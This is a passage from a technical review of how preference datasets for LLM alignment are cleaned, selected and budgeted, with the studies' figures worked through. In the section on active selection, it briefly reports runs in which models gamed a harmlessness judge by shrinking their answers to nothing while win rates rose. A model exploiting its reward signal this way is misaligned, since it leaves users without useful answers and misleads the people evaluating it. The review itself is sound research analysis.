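Removal beat flipping in 16 of the 20 direct comparisons, as the calculation above predicts for an imperfect auditor. Yeh and Li offer another reason, based on reading 50 of the HelpSteer2 pairs that the majority rejected. Many of the prompts were vague, including plain greetings and requests to describe products without any information about them. Both answers to such prompts tend to be poor, so swapping the labels cannot fix the pair.

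A committee makes fewer mistakes than a single model if its members make mistakes on different pairs. With six independent reward models that are each right 80% of the time, at least four would reject a wrong label in 90% of cases and a right label in only 2%. Requiring all six to reject would catch only 26% of the wrong labels. This might be why the unanimous rule helps less, but it doesn't explain why the rule cut the reward on SafeRLHF from 6.32 to 3.27. The majority rule, which removes all the same pairs and more, raised it to 8.48. Results on this dataset may vary a lot between training runs, which would make the other large differences in that column less reliable too.

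Majority removal carried over fairly well to other training methods. It raised the average reward in 30 of 32 combinations of dataset and algorithm, all with Llama 3 8B. Across five base models trained with DPO, it raised the reward in 15 of 20 cases. It helped every model on HH-RLHF and SafeRLHF, but failed in five cases on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2. Keeping the prompts with the most tags helped in only half of the 20 cases, so success with one model is weak evidence that it will help another.

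Yeh and Li also report a "win-tie rate", the share of prompts on which GPT-4o judges the model trained on cleaned data to be at least as good as the one trained on the original data. Two equally good models that tie on 30% of prompts would each score 65%, so the many values between 60% and 70% are not clear evidence of improvement. For example, removing the 20% of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest reward margins gave a win-tie rate of 68% but a lower average reward than no cleaning.

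Cleaning can also take longer than training. For HH-RLHF, the committee took up to six hours on four GPUs, while SFT and DPO together took under three and a half. Having GPT-4o check the dataset cost about $350. Someone who will train only one model may be better off putting that time or money into new labels or a second training run.

### Bias in the auditor

An audit can avoid relying on outside judgments by training reward models on the dataset itself and looking for labels that contradict the rest. One method in Yeh and Li's benchmark does this with eight reward models. It can find random errors because they don't fit the general pattern. But if the annotators consistently favoured long answers, the reward models will learn to favour them too, and the labels that look wrong will be those that correctly favour a short answer.

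An outside reward model may have biases similar to the dataset's. FsfairX was trained partly on UltraFeedback, one of the datasets Djuhera and colleagues used it to check. They also compared it with another reward model, Skywork, on TuluDPO and ORPO, and found that the score differences from the two models had similar overall distributions. The models could still flag different labels as wrong. Even if they flag the same ones, a shared bias could be the reason.

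A vote among several models has the same limit. If all six members of a committee favour long answers, they misjudge the same pairs, and the majority vote is no more accurate than a single member's. Yeh and Li warn that automatic cleaning may remove minority viewpoints, which a model trained on majority opinion can flag as noise.

The final evaluation may not reveal the problem, because reward models select the data and another reward model grades the result. Yeh and Li repeated the grading with two more reward models. Majority removal ranked first on all four datasets with one, but on only two with the other, which scored the uncleaned version of UltraFeedback higher. They also compared GPT-4o's judgements with human ones on 50 prompts and report high agreement, but don't give the figure. Djuhera and colleagues' benchmarks are a stronger check, since most have fixed answers or automatic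 tests. The reward filter's gains there cannot come only from agreement between reward models, although these benchmarks don't measure tone or how well an answer suits its reader.

A reward model can therefore improve a dataset even if it is not reliable on every label. Yeh and Li had no correct labels, so they could not measure how many bad pairs each method caught or how many good ones it removed. Having people relabel a few hundred random pairs, without seeing the original labels or the reward scores, would give a rough estimate of both. Comparing the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers among the removed pairs would take almost no extra work. If the chosen answer is the shorter one much more often there than in the rest of the dataset, the reward model may be removing pairs in which the shorter answer was better.

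## Choosing preference pairs by reward margin and difficulty

Even after cleaning, a preference dataset usually has more pairs than a small budget allows. Researchers mostly choose among them by reward margin, but they disagree about which pairs to keep.

Some keep the largest explicit margins, because a label is less likely to be wrong when a reward model gives the two answers very different scores. Others keep the smallest implicit margins, because the language model has not yet learned to tell those answers apart. Huang and colleagues combine the two arguments and keep the pairs whose explicit margin most exceeds the implicit one. The rules can disagree completely:

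| Pair | Explicit margin | Implicit margin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 2.5 | 0.2 | 2.3 |
| C | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

If the budget allows only one pair, the first rule selects A, which the language model already ranks with confidence. The second selects C, even though the reward model scores its two answers almost equally. The third selects B, because the reward model gives its answers clearly different scores and the language model has not learned that difference.

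### The alignment potential metric

Huang and colleagues call their measure alignment potential:

M_AP = |r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)| − |r̂(x, chosen) − r̂(x, rejected)|

Here r is the reward model's score and r̂ is the implicit reward. In the derivation of DPO, the ideal model's implicit margin equals the explicit margin, so the difference between the two estimates how much the model still has to learn from a pair.

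The absolute values protect against errors by the reward model. In the earlier example of an incorrect answer labelled as chosen, the margins were 6.2 and −5.5. Without absolute values, the pair would score 11.7, nearly seven times the dataset's average, and would be among the first selected. With them, it scores 0.7, below the average of about 1.3. But a pair also scores low when the label is right and the language model is confidently wrong, which is when training could help most.

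The result also depends on the parameter β, which sets the scale of the implicit margins. If we multiply the implicit margins in the table by less than 0.45, A has the largest difference, and if we multiply them by more than 22, C does. Huang and colleagues list the need to tune β as a limitation.

Before training, DPO's implicit margin is zero for every pair. Huang and colleagues therefore use the implicit reward from SimPO, a variant of DPO. This reward is β times an answer's average log-probability per token, so it measures how probable the answer is under the current model rather than how preference training has changed that probability.

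Selecting pairs by alignment potential beat random selection on two datasets of about 60,000 pairs, one with answers from Llama 3 8B and one with answers from Gemma 2 9B. Each model trained on the top 40%, or about 24,000 pairs. Compared with random subsets of the same size, the selected pairs raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 by 2.5 points for Llama and 6.2 for Gemma, and the win rate on Arena-Hard by 4.7 and 7.1 points. Alignment potential also beat selection by either margin alone.

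Another experiment gave less consistent gains. Huang and colleagues trained models on 10,000 pairs plus another 10,000 from one of three sources: more ordinary UltraFeedback prompts, or machine-written prompts selected by explicit margin or by alignment potential. These are the length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Additional 10,000 pairs | Llama, DPO | Llama, SimPO | Gemma, DPO | Gemma, SimPO |
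|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts | 42.7 | 35.8 | 62.6 | 66.4 |
| New prompts, explicit margin | 40.0 | 41.1 | 63.3 | 66.8 |
| New prompts, alignment potential | 42.8 | 43.8 | 63.9 | 66.9 |

Alignment potential came first each time, but only Llama with SimPO shows a large advantage over ordinary prompts.

Huang and colleagues also prove that always training on the pair with the largest gap takes less than half as many steps as random sampling to reach the same error. The proof assumes access to the true rewards, so it does not cover pairs whose gap is large because the reward model is wrong.

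### What a small margin can mean

A language model might give both answers in a pair almost the same implicit reward for several reasons:

- The difference is subtle. Two correct answers explain why water boils sooner on a mountain, and one is slightly clearer.
- The label is wrong. The chosen answer says that 17 × 24 is 418, and the rejected one says 408.
- The pair is beyond the model's capacity. Two long proofs differ in one invalid step that the model cannot detect.

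The first pair may be worth training on. The second should be relabeled or removed, and the third may help only a larger model. Wrong labels are probably not rare. *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (2025) cites an estimate that 20% to 40% of preference data is noisy.

A small explicit margin is ambiguous too. It can mean that the answers are equally good, or that the reward model cannot judge them.

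### Confident pairs and contradicted labels

*Less is More* argues statistically for selecting pairs with large margins, treating each label as the true difference in reward plus a random error. An error of −1 reverses the label if the true difference is 0.3, but not if it is 4. Training on reversed labels shrinks the differences the model learns towards zero. Selecting pairs with large margins removes most of the reversed labels. It also favours pairs whose error widened the margin, which increases the learned differences again.

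The paper's method, BeeS, requires both margins to be large. It converts each margin to a probability that the label is right, on a straight line between a lower and an upper limit, and combines the two:

p = p₁p₂ / [p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)]

If the limits are −5 and 5, pair A gets probabilities of 0.90 and 0.85, which combine to 0.98. The combined probabilities for B and C are 0.76 and 0.54, so BeeS selects A. A margin at or below the lower limit gets a probability of zero, which makes the combined probability zero unless the other margin has reached the upper limit.

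To compare the ends of each ranking, *Less is More* trained Llama 3.2 3B with DPO on 2,000 pairs at a time. The implicit margins came from another copy of the model, trained on 2,000 random pairs. GPT-4 judged the win rates:

| Training pairs | Reddit summaries | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 46.5 | 84.3 | 82.9 |
| Explicit margin, most positive | 66.3 | 82.3 | 91.2 |
| Explicit margin, near zero | 42.0 | 76.5 | 73.3 |
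| Explicit margin, most negative | 22.0 | 69.8 | 25.8 |
| Implicit margin, most positive | 30.8 | 92.3 | 89.8 |
| Implicit margin, near zero | 43.0 | 81.3 | 77.1 |
| Implicit margin, most negative | 19.8 | 32.0 | 37.0 |
| BeeS | 83.3 | 90.3 | 91.7 |
| Full dataset | 36.8 | 92.0 | 81.0 |

Pairs with margins near zero did worse than random pairs in all six comparisons, and pairs with strongly negative margins did far worse. The training loss fell as quickly on the negative pairs as on the positive ones, so the model learned the contradicted labels easily. A rule that uses absolute values cannot distinguish negative pairs from positive ones. Pairs with large implicit margins also did worse than random pairs on the summaries.

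With 6,000 pairs, or 10% of the data, BeeS beat the full dataset in four experiments with Llama 3 8B, by 1.4 to 4.1 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2. Its lead over selecting pairs by the better of the two margins alone was only 0.2 to 1.3 points. With Qwen 2.5 14B, it beat the full dataset by 0.2 points.

Qi, Xu and Jin (2025), in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap*, argue for selecting pairs with small implicit reward margins. DPO gives little gradient weight to a pair that the model already ranks correctly by a large margin, so training on that pair changes the model very little.

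The argument doesn't fully fit their method. They describe negative margins as undesirable, but they rank pairs by signed margin and keep the smallest, so they select the most negative pairs first. The margins also come from a different model, an 8-billion-parameter Llama already trained on preferences. The model they train starts with every margin at zero, so all pairs initially have the same weight.

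Qi and colleagues selected 10% of four datasets. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma reward model on each selection and measured its accuracy on RewardBench. They also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with DPO and measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2:

| Dataset | Reward model: selected | Random | Full | DPO: selected | Random | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
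| SHP | 70.6 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 17.9 | 16.6 | 17.8 |
| Skywork | 75.9 | 71.9 | 78.1 | 20.6 | 19.6 | 18.1 |
| UltraFeedback | 73.3 | 70.2 | 73.9 | 18.4 | 17.5 | 18.4 |
| RLHFlow | 75.2 | 73.9 | 75.6 | 19.9 | 18.6 | 18.7 |

The selected pairs beat random ones in all eight comparisons. The four gains with DPO are about one point, which is less than the standard error of a win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts, but it is encouraging that all four are positive. The comparison with full data is weaker than the paper suggests. The paper claims that the selected pairs beat the full dataset in over 67.5% of cases, but they do so in only 11 of its 20 reward-model results.

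These results are hard to reconcile with the table from *Less is More*, where training on the UltraFeedback pairs with the most negative implicit margins gave very poor results. Subset size may partly explain the difference. The 2,000 most negative pairs are about 3% of UltraFeedback, while Qi and colleagues kept 10%, so harmful pairs may make up a smaller share of their selection. Their tests on SHP fit this explanation. Training on the 5% of pairs with the smallest margins gave a RewardBench accuracy of 62.8, and adding the next 5% raised it to 70.6. But the improvement could also come from doubling the data, and there was no random 5% subset for comparison.

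The models that computed the margins also differed. A model trained on only 2,000 pairs may give negative margins to many pairs that a fully trained model ranks correctly. Counting the negative margins in each selection would show whether the two methods chose similar pairs.

### Pairs beyond the model's capacity

Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, drop hard pairs even when the labels are right. They measure a pair's difficulty by the DPO loss of a model that was not trained on it. To get this loss for every pair, they split the dataset in half, train a model on each half and use it to score the other half. They do this three times and average each pair's losses. Their method, Selective DPO, trains on the pairs with the lowest loss, starting with the easiest.

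A low loss means a large positive implicit margin, so this rule keeps pairs from the opposite end of the ranking to those Qi and colleagues keep. Pairs A, B and C would have losses of 0.03, 0.60 and 0.64. Scoring requires training six models on half the data each, which takes as much computation as three runs on the full dataset.

Difficulty measured this way is fairly stable. Gao and colleagues trained each of four models ten times and recorded when each of 300 test pairs became reliably distinguishable. The order was similar across runs, and its correlation with the validation loss was above 0.92 for every model.

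Llama 3 8B scored 24.9 on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 after Selective DPO training on the easiest half of UltraFeedback, compared with 18.2 after ordinary DPO. Mistral 7B scored 27.1, compared with 15.1. The gains in raw win rate were larger, at 9.8 and 16.4 points, partly because Selective DPO tends to produce longer answers. The ordinary DPO scores come from an earlier paper, and the comparison doesn't include models trained on a random half of the dataset.

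Gao and colleagues then asked why the hard pairs did harm. Flipping the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs did not help, and neither did changing the learning rate or mixing random pairs into every batch. They conclude that label noise is not the main cause, but the flipping test only makes it unlikely that most of these labels were wrong. If 40% of them were wrong, flipping them all would leave 60% wrong.

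The evidence about capacity comes from three sizes of Qwen 2.5, trained on a dataset of 7,000 pairs. Gao and colleagues fitted curves to ten runs for each size and estimated that the 3-billion-parameter model did best with the easiest 64% of the pairs, and the 14-billion-parameter model with the easiest 81%. A larger model may be able to learn distinctions that a smaller one cannot, but it may also be less sensitive to wrong labels. In experiments by Wang, Liu and colleagues, flipped labels did much less damage to the larger of two reward models.

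Qi and colleagues report that their method beats Selective DPO, but they gave both methods only 10% of the data. A model may have little to learn from the easiest 10%, and Gao and colleagues found that keeping too few pairs hurts performance. Qi and colleagues also describe Selective DPO as using a reward model's uncertainty, which the original procedure does not use.

### Training on hard pairs with a different loss

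A pair can be unsuitable for DPO but still contain a good answer. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, define a pair's difficulty by the difference between the ratings a language model gave its two answers when the dataset was built, which takes no extra computation. They split UltraFeedback into three difficulty levels and trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on 5,000 pairs from each. The win rate fell as the rating difference got smaller.

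They attribute this to likelihood displacement, in which training makes both answers less probable. Suppose the log-probability of the chosen answer falls from −50 to −55 and that of the rejected answer falls from −52 to −67. With β at 0.1, the implicit margin grows by 1.0 and the DPO loss falls, even though the chosen answer is now less likely. If the two answers are very similar, lowering the probability of one can easily lower that of the other.

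Their method, MixDPO, first trains with DPO on the easier pairs. It then uses the 7,387 pairs with a rating difference below 0.5 for supervised fine-tuning on the chosen answers alone. This makes those answers more probable, and a wrong label does little damage if both answers are good. These are the results with Llama 3 8B:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
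|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.4 | 16.8 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.9 | 30.4 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.4 | 36.7 | 16.6 |

MixDPO scores higher on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on Arena-Hard, so it is not a clear improvement for this model. With Mistral 7B, it gained 2.5 points on length-corrected AlpacaEval 2 and 0.2 on Arena-Hard. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1.5 moved about half the dataset to supervised fine-tuning, and the length-corrected score dropped from 14.4 to 3.8, almost the same as before preference training.

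Pang and colleagues' results for Selective DPO also differ from the original ones. They used a different judge, which could explain some of the gap between 24.9 and 8.9 on the same base model. But when they started from an instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B, Selective DPO scored 3.3 and ordinary DPO scored 19.5. A drop that large could come from unsuitable training settings, so it is weak evidence against the method.

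### The influence of each pair

Margins are indirect measures of whether a pair helps. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimate the effect on a validation set:

influence(pair) = (average validation gradient) · (gradient of the pair)

This is the inner product from the section on relevance, applied to the DPO loss, so a high value predicts that training on the pair will lower the validation loss.

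In these experiments, pairs with larger implicit margins tended to have higher influence, with a correlation of 0.67 for Llama 3.2 1B. Pairs with small margins get more weight in the gradient, but this result weakens the case for choosing them on that basis, because a large gradient is useful only if it points in a helpful direction.

Zhang and colleagues took 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They divided the training pairs into thirds by influence and continued training small Qwen and Llama models on each third. Low-influence pairs raised the test loss and pushed the average test margin below zero. Medium-influence pairs steadily lowered the loss and raised the margin.

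With high-influence pairs, the test loss first fell and then rose, while the average margin kept growing. This can happen if a few margins become very large and others shrink. For example, two pairs that each have a margin of 1 have an average loss of 0.31. If the margins change to 6 and −2, the average margin doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the highest influence values partly reflect overfitting to the validation set, and that pairs with medium influence are best.

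Computing influence for the 5,000 pairs took about ten hours with the 1-billion-parameter Llama. LossDiff-IRM replaces influence with two scores that took five minutes to compute. One is the implicit margin, and the other is the pair's loss under the current model minus its loss under a copy trained on the validation set. The five minutes do not include training the two models. LossDiff-IRM keeps pairs in the middle range of both scores.

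They also compared their method with alignment potential. The table shows length-corrected win rates against the SFT model, averaged over four tests:

| Training data | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Full dataset | 77.8 | 61.8 |
| Random 64% | 75.0 | 61.6 |
| Alignment potential | 80.2 | 68.1 |
| LossDiff-IRM, 64% | 86.6 | 68.7 |

LossDiff-IRM has a clear lead with Llama and almost none with Qwen. The paper reports an 11.4% gain over full data with Llama, which is a relative gain; the absolute difference is 8.8 points. Even the pairs LossDiff-IRM dropped were of some use, since a Llama model trained only on them beat the SFT model in 61% to 64% of comparisons on three tests.

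The validation set determines which pairs count as helpful. *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (2025) applies influence estimates to reward models and recommends designing the validation set for its intended use. For example, someone could find labels that favour length over quality by using validation pairs in which the shorter answer is better.

### Which conflicts the experiments resolve

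The rules are harder to compare than their names suggest, because each study measures something different and keeps a different share of the data:

| Study | Score | Pairs kept for DPO or SimPO | Main share tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Less is More* | Explicit and implicit margins, signed | Large on both | 10% |
| Huang and colleagues | Explicit minus implicit margin, absolute | Largest difference | 40% |
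| Qi and colleagues | Implicit margin, signed | Smallest | 10% |
| Gao and colleagues | DPO loss on unseen pairs | Lowest loss | 50% |
| Pang and colleagues | Difference in ratings | Largest; the rest go to SFT | About 88% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Implicit margin and loss difference | Middle of both | 52% to 64% |

The experiments show fairly clearly that pairs with strongly negative margins are risky to train on, whatever their absolute margin. In these pairs, a reward model or a trained language model scores the rejected response well above the chosen one. The results from Qi and colleagues are the main exception, and nobody has fully explained them yet.

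The experiments also show that a pair's value depends on the training objective. Supervised fine-tuning on the hardest tenth of UltraFeedback improved some results, but using it on half the dataset removed nearly all the benefit of preference training. A selection rule tested with DPO may therefore not work with another method.

It is less clear how far a pair's value depends on the model. Zhang and colleagues found that their selections overlapped more within model families than across them, and concluded that a pair can help one model and harm another. Other results suggest that difficulty rankings transfer reasonably well between models. Qi and colleagues computed margins with three families of models, and the resulting selections gave RewardBench scores between 74.9 and 75.9. Gao and colleagues found that a 7-billion-parameter model did only slightly worse when trained in an order set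 by a 3-billion-parameter model than in an order set by its own ranking. Two models can have similar difficulty rankings and still differ in how many of the harder pairs they can learn from.

Nobody has settled what to do with pairs whose implicit margin is close to zero. In *Less is More*, training on these pairs gave slightly worse results than training on random pairs, but they can score highly on alignment potential if their explicit margin is large, as pair B does. The two findings are compatible if a large explicit margin separates the learnable pairs from the ambiguous ones. Researchers could test this by grouping these pairs by explicit margin and having people relabel a sample from each group. Training small and large models on each group would help distinguish wrong labels from pairs beyond a model's capacity.

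## Spending a fixed budget on new preference labels

The selection rules in the previous section choose among pairs that are already labelled. If the budget pays for new labels instead, as in active learning, a program can compute the size of a pair's margin but not whether the margin will agree with the label, so a rule that drops pairs with strongly negative margins can't be used yet.

### What a label costs

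*Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) reports that a preference label cost $0.67 from a commercial service that employs people and $0.0011 from GPT-4o in February 2025. An answer for SFT cost between $0.50 and $1.00 from a person and $0.0023 from GPT-4o. Training costs very little by comparison, at no more than $0.0003 per example for models of up to 8 billion parameters, according to *Scaling Near-Optimal SFT-RL Annotation Budget Allocation from Small to Large LLMs* (Wang, Verma and colleagues, 2026).

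At these prices, $1,000 buys about 1,490 human labels or 909,000 model labels. The model labels may be less accurate, though, and someone also has to generate the answers for 909,000 pairs.

A similar choice between quantity and quality comes up when people do all the labelling. Suppose each annotator picks the better answer 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three is then right with probability

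0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

With three votes per pair, the same $1,000 buys about 500 pairs with 78.4% accuracy instead of 1,490 pairs with 70%. For training, the single labels are probably the better purchase. If errors are random, the information in a label is roughly proportional to (2a − 1)², where a is its accuracy. This is 0.16 for one vote and 0.32 for three, so three votes provide twice the information at three times the price. If a single vote is more than 50% accurate, adding two more always multiplies the information by less than 2.25.

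Extra votes make more sense for a test set, where a wrong label distorts every later comparison, or when a project has run out of useful pairs.

### The active learning loop

Active preference learning starts with a pool of prompts and a small set of labelled pairs. As *CoAct* (2026) defines it, each round has these steps:

1. Draw a batch of prompts from the pool.
2. Have the current model write several answers to each prompt.
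3. Score the possible pairs and select the best M.
4. Pay for labels on those pairs.
5. Add them to the labelled set and train the model.

The next round uses the updated model, so the answers stay on-policy and the scores reflect what the model has learned.

*Active Preference Learning for Large Language Models* (2024) proposed choosing prompts by predictive entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many different answers:

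H(x) = −E[log π(y|x)] ≈ −(1/N) Σ log π(y_n|x)

The exact entropy is an average over every possible answer, so the program estimates it from N sampled answers. Suppose three answers to "What is the capital of France?" have log-probabilities of −0.5, −0.5 and −2, and three answers to "Write a toast for my sister's wedding" have log-probabilities of −80, −95 and −110. The estimated entropy is the negative of the mean log-probability, which is 1 for the first prompt and 95 for the second, so the program chooses the toast prompt. Much of this difference comes from length, because an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. Selecting by entropy therefore tends to favor prompts that call for long answers.

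The same paper also proposed scoring pairs by how certain the model is about the preference, using r̂, the implicit reward from DPO:

margin = |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)|

If four versions of the toast have implicit rewards of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.6, the margin between the best and worst is 1.8, and the Bradley-Terry formula gives the best an 86% chance of beating the worst. The margin between the top two is 0.3, which gives the best a 57% chance of beating the second.

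Researchers disagree about which of these pairs to label. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues for labeling near-ties, because their outcomes are the hardest to predict. If the model's predictions are well calibrated, a label carries 0.98 bits of information for the close pair and 0.59 bits for the other. But the model may predict a near-tie because people are evenly split, in which case another label teaches it almost nothing.

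*Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* (2024) therefore targets epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more data could remove. Its method, BAL-PM, also favours prompts from sparsely covered regions of the embedding space. Projects buy labels in large batches because annotators work in parallel and retraining is expensive. Without a rule for diversity, a batch could fill up with near-copies of one uncertain prompt.

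Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, instead select pairs with a large predicted gap in quality. They report that this matched or beat static baselines with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data.

### Active selection against random pairs

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues compared active selection with random pairs under the same labelling budget. Their active method picks the prompts with the highest entropy and then, among the answers to those prompts, the pairs with the largest implicit margins. They trained four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters using online DPO, which collects labels on the model's own answers throughout training. The data covered harmlessness and helpfulness from HH-RLHF and general instructions from UltraFeedback, with 10,000 examples for each.

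All the labels came from automatic judges: a weak reward model based on DeBERTa, a safety reward model called Beaver, a strong reward model from the Skywork series, and three sizes of GPT-5. The judge that labelled the training pairs also determined the win rate against the SFT model.

Active selection had no consistent advantage over random selection. Random pairs gave the higher win rate, averaged over three seeds, in 17 of the 27 combinations of model, dataset and judge. With the 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 and the GPT-5 judges, random pairs reached win rates of 53% to 58%, while active selection stayed between 49% and 52%, which left the model about level with the SFT model it started from.

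The preference for large margins may be part of the reason. If the model is well calibrated, DPO's expected gradient weight is 0.24 for the toasts with a margin of 1.8 and 0.49 for those with a margin of 0.3. Selecting large implicit margins therefore spends most of the budget on labels that confirm what the model has already learned. Melikidze and colleagues look for gaps in predicted quality, which are probably closer to explicit margins, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

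Active selection was also slow. Each cycle of selecting pairs and updating the model took 181 seconds on one GPU, 20.2 times as long as the 9 seconds for random pairs. Whether this matters depends on the price of labels. If a cycle buys 64 labels, the batch size in these experiments, and the GPU costs $3 an hour, the extra time costs about $0.14, compared with $0.07 for 64 model labels and $43 for 64 human labels. For a project that pays people, saving even 1% of the labels would more than cover the extra computing cost, so the poor win rates are a stronger argument against active selection than the slowdown.

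Oh and colleagues also tracked average accuracy on seven standard benchmarks. The table shows some of the harmlessness results, in percent:

| Model and judge | Win rate: random | Win rate: active | Benchmark change: random | Benchmark change: active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Beaver | 54.9 | 75.9 | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Gemma 2B, DeBERTa | 78.9 | 97.4 | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, DeBERTa | 73.7 | 96.5 | −11.5 | −0.9 |
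| Qwen3 1.7B, DeBERTa | 97.9 | 96.7 | −5.3 | −2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 78.5 | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, GPT-5-mini | 85.1 | 66.4 | +0.5 | +0.7 |

The results for Gemma 2B favour active selection most clearly. Its benchmark scores fell sharply on average with random pairs and hardly changed with active selection. The results for random pairs varied so much between seeds that most of the loss probably comes from individual runs that collapsed. In one run with Gemma and Beaver, the average answer shrank from 206 characters to nothing while the win rate rose above 70%, which is possible because a judge of harmlessness can rate an empty answer above one that might offend.

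The paper suggests that active selection may make fragile training runs more stable, but the evidence is thin. Average benchmark scores fell by more than 9% in six of the 27 combinations with random pairs and in three with active selection. On UltraFeedback with the DeBERTa judge, however, Llama lost 9.4% with active selection and gained 1.1% with random pairs. Checking benchmarks during training and restarting a collapsed run may be a cheaper safeguard than active selection, at least when a model supplies the labels.

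The paper also reports that models trained with the weak DeBERTa judge often reached win rates above 90% while losing more than 10% on the benchmarks. Its averages support this only in part. In the two settings with average losses above 10%, the average win rates were 74% and 79%. The spread between seeds implies that two of the three runs in each setting exceeded 90%, but it doesn't show whether those runs had the large losses. Qwen3 is a clearer but milder example, with a win rate of 97.9% and a benchmark loss of 5.3%.

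Oh and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only one active method, on models of up to 7 billion parameters. Their results therefore don't rule out methods that select near-ties or add diversity, as BAL-PM does. The datasets also don't focus on programming or long reasoning, where random answers may provide a useful contrast less often. Human labels could change the result, since people and automatic judges make different mistakes.

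### Dividing the budget between SFT and preference data

Preference labels and SFT answers are paid for from the same budget. Raghavendra and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models to compare ways of dividing a budget of up to 20,000 examples between the two. The tasks were summarisation, helpfulness, following instructions and school mathematics. Each model went through SFT first and then preference training, mostly with DPO.

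With fewer than 1,000 examples, spending the whole budget on SFT worked best. With larger budgets, the best mixtures usually contained more preference data, often about three pairs for every SFT example. On three of the four tasks, 5,000 examples with a quarter of them for SFT did as well as 20,000 with three quarters for SFT.

Leaving out SFT worked badly, especially in mathematics. The base model often answered a problem with a single word or phrase, while the training pairs contained step-by-step solutions. DPO penalises large departures from the reference model, so the model learned the new format slowly. Spending less than 10% of the budget on SFT before DPO improved results on GSM8K by 15% to 20%.

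How far a budget goes past these thresholds depends on whether people or models produce the data. If a human-written answer costs $0.75, a $1,000 budget with a quarter for SFT buys 333 answers and about 1,120 preference labels. That is roughly 1,450 examples, barely above the range where SFT alone did best. At GPT-4o's prices, the same split buys nearly 800,000 examples, far more than any of these experiments used.

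Raghavendra and colleagues also simulated other prices, with an SFT answer costing between a fifth of and ten times as much as a preference label. After some initial SFT, it was usually better to spend on preference data. More SFT made sense when the budget was small or answers were much cheaper than labels.

Wang, Verma and colleagues asked how precise the division needs to be. They define a near-optimal region as every SFT share r whose score is within a tolerance ε of the best:

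score(r) ≥ (1 − ε) × best score

Suppose SFT shares of 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% give scores of 50, 72, 74, 71 and 64. With a tolerance of 5%, any score of at least 70.3 (95% of the best score) is good enough, so the region runs from 25% to 75%. In the paper's experiments with two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters, a tolerance of 10% usually gave a region that covered between 55% and 75% of all possible divisions.

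The region generally widened as models grew, up to the 14 billion parameters they tested, partly because 5% of a higher best score allows a larger drop in points. It also tended to widen as SFT answers became more expensive relative to preference labels. Similar patterns appeared when they replaced DPO with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that scores new answers during training.

Near-optimal regions also carried over from small models to large ones more reliably than the single best share. Wang, Verma and colleagues therefore recommend testing five shares on the smallest model in a family, choosing a tolerance of 5% to 10%, and using the middle of the resulting region for the large model. In runs with 1 to 8 billion parameters, the share chosen this way was within the tolerance in 94.3% of cases at 5% and 97.1% at 10%.

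If the labels don't exist yet, a project would have to buy twice its budget in data to find out how to spend it, because testing an SFT share of 100% takes a full budget of SFT answers and testing 0% takes a full budget of preference labels. Smaller trials could reduce the cost, but results below 5,000 examples were so noisy that the study left them out of its main analysis. The procedure is more practical when similar data already exists or a model can label the data cheaply. Otherwise, the width of the region suggests that a rough division, such as half and half, will often be good enough.

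*Labels or Preferences?* (2026) theoretically studies a related problem, in which one budget pays for both correct labels and preferences. It treats unpurchased labels as missing data, and derives a rule for choosing which labels to buy and a method for learning from the mix of labels and preferences.

### Sharing the work between people and models

A project can also combine expensive human labels with cheap model labels. *CoAct* does this within the active loop, where the model labels some pairs itself and sends M others to an outside annotator. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) did it on a much larger scale in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. They collected 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, used people and language models to curate 26 million of them, and trained eight reward models on the curated pairs.

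The first stage covered fewer than a million preference pairs in eight rounds. Language models described each pair, including the type of task, how controversial it was and what a good answer should contain. People then verified some of the pairs. They could use search engines and language models, but had to make the final decision themselves.

After each round, a reward model trained on the model-labelled pairs was tested on the human-verified ones. For each verified pair, the program then retrieved similar unverified pairs, up to eight if the reward model had ranked the verified pair wrongly. If the reward model had given the correct ranking a probability p above 0.5, the program retrieved 8 × (1 − p) pairs, rounded up, which is four for p = 0.6 and one for p = 0.95. Language models labelled the retrieved pairs, with similar human-verified pairs in the prompt as examples. This is a form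 of active selection that uses errors confirmed by people as well as the model's own uncertainty.

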